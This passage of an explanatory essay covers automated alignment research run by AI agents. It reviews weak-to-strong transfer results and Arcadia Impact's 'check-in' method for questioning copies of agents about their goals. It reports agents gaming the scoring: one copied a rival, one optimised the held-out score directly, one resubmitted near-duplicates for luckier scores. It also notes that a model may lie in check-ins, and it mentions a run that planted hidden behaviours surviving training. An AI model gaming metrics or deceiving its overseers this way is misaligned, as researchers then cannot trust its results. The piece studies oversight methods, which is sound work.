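A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but the full account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat, not the one that scored 0.97. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences between the two replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the top method would perform at that scale. Both this method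 and the one that failed on coding needed good predictions from an untrained strong model and didn't get them. A developer could measure the quality of those predictions before applying either method.

These transfer results are endpoints, but Wen and colleagues describe in detail five other methods that could supply points for a curve. Their chat scores are 0.62, 0.68, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.93. Applying them to mathematics and coding would show whether higher chat scores went with better transfer. However, each agent started with its own research direction, so neighbouring points could differ because only one of the methods depends on the strong model's untrained predictions, rather than because of search budget. A single agent's successive best methods would make a cleaner curve against time. For the overall curve, it would help to label each point with the information its method relies on.

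### Asking agents about their goal

A curve of scores doesn't show what the agents did to raise them. Arcadia Impact's August 2026 forum post, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, offers a way to find out in its account of three runs.

In the first run, agents had to teach a model made-up associations, for example between a colour, an animal and a shape, without making it less coherent. The best score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well.

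In the logs, one agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another decided that the public test was uninformative and optimised the held-out score directly. A third, mentioned earlier, submitted near-duplicates in the hope of a luckier score. Arcadia found these episodes through "check-ins". The researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently without other agents, a leaderboard or a single winner. A judge model then rates the agent's stated goal and its behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing what the researchers wanted).

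The agent with the near-duplicates admitted that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. It kept going because the final ranking counted each agent's best score. That answer points to a fault in the rules that the developer would not have seen from the staircase alone. The developer can fix it by retraining the leading methods and ranking them on fresh questions.

Check-ins work well alongside a far-holdout curve because they help show when something changed. If the rating drops after 80 scored methods while the development score keeps rising, the developer knows which incumbents to retrain and which code to read first. Check-ins question a copy of the agent, so they don't disturb the original, and they don't use up any of a sealed holdout. Arcadia notes that researchers can run them from the saved conversations after the search has finished.

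An agent's check-in answers are weaker evidence than its submissions. Arcadia warns that a model can lie in a check-in, and asking about a leaderboard may prompt the agent to talk about one. An agent that sincerely believes its method detects faulty programs, when the method actually detects who wrote them, will describe the right goal and get a high rating. A low rating doesn't prove that the results are bad either, since Arcadia judged that the cheating in the first run hadn't spoiled that run's overall quality.

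The researcher had completely written off a repeat of the run where agents gathered evidence for a blog post. The check-ins showed that this was too harsh, because the repeat included stretches of real work. In one, an agent stopped resubmitting after a restart and collected data from a research forum instead, though it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

A flat curve can be just as misleading as a rising one. In the remaining run, the task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The agents reached the top of the scoring scale almost at once, so the leaderboard could not show any further progress. They then designed harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat of the run went much the same way. Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three runs.
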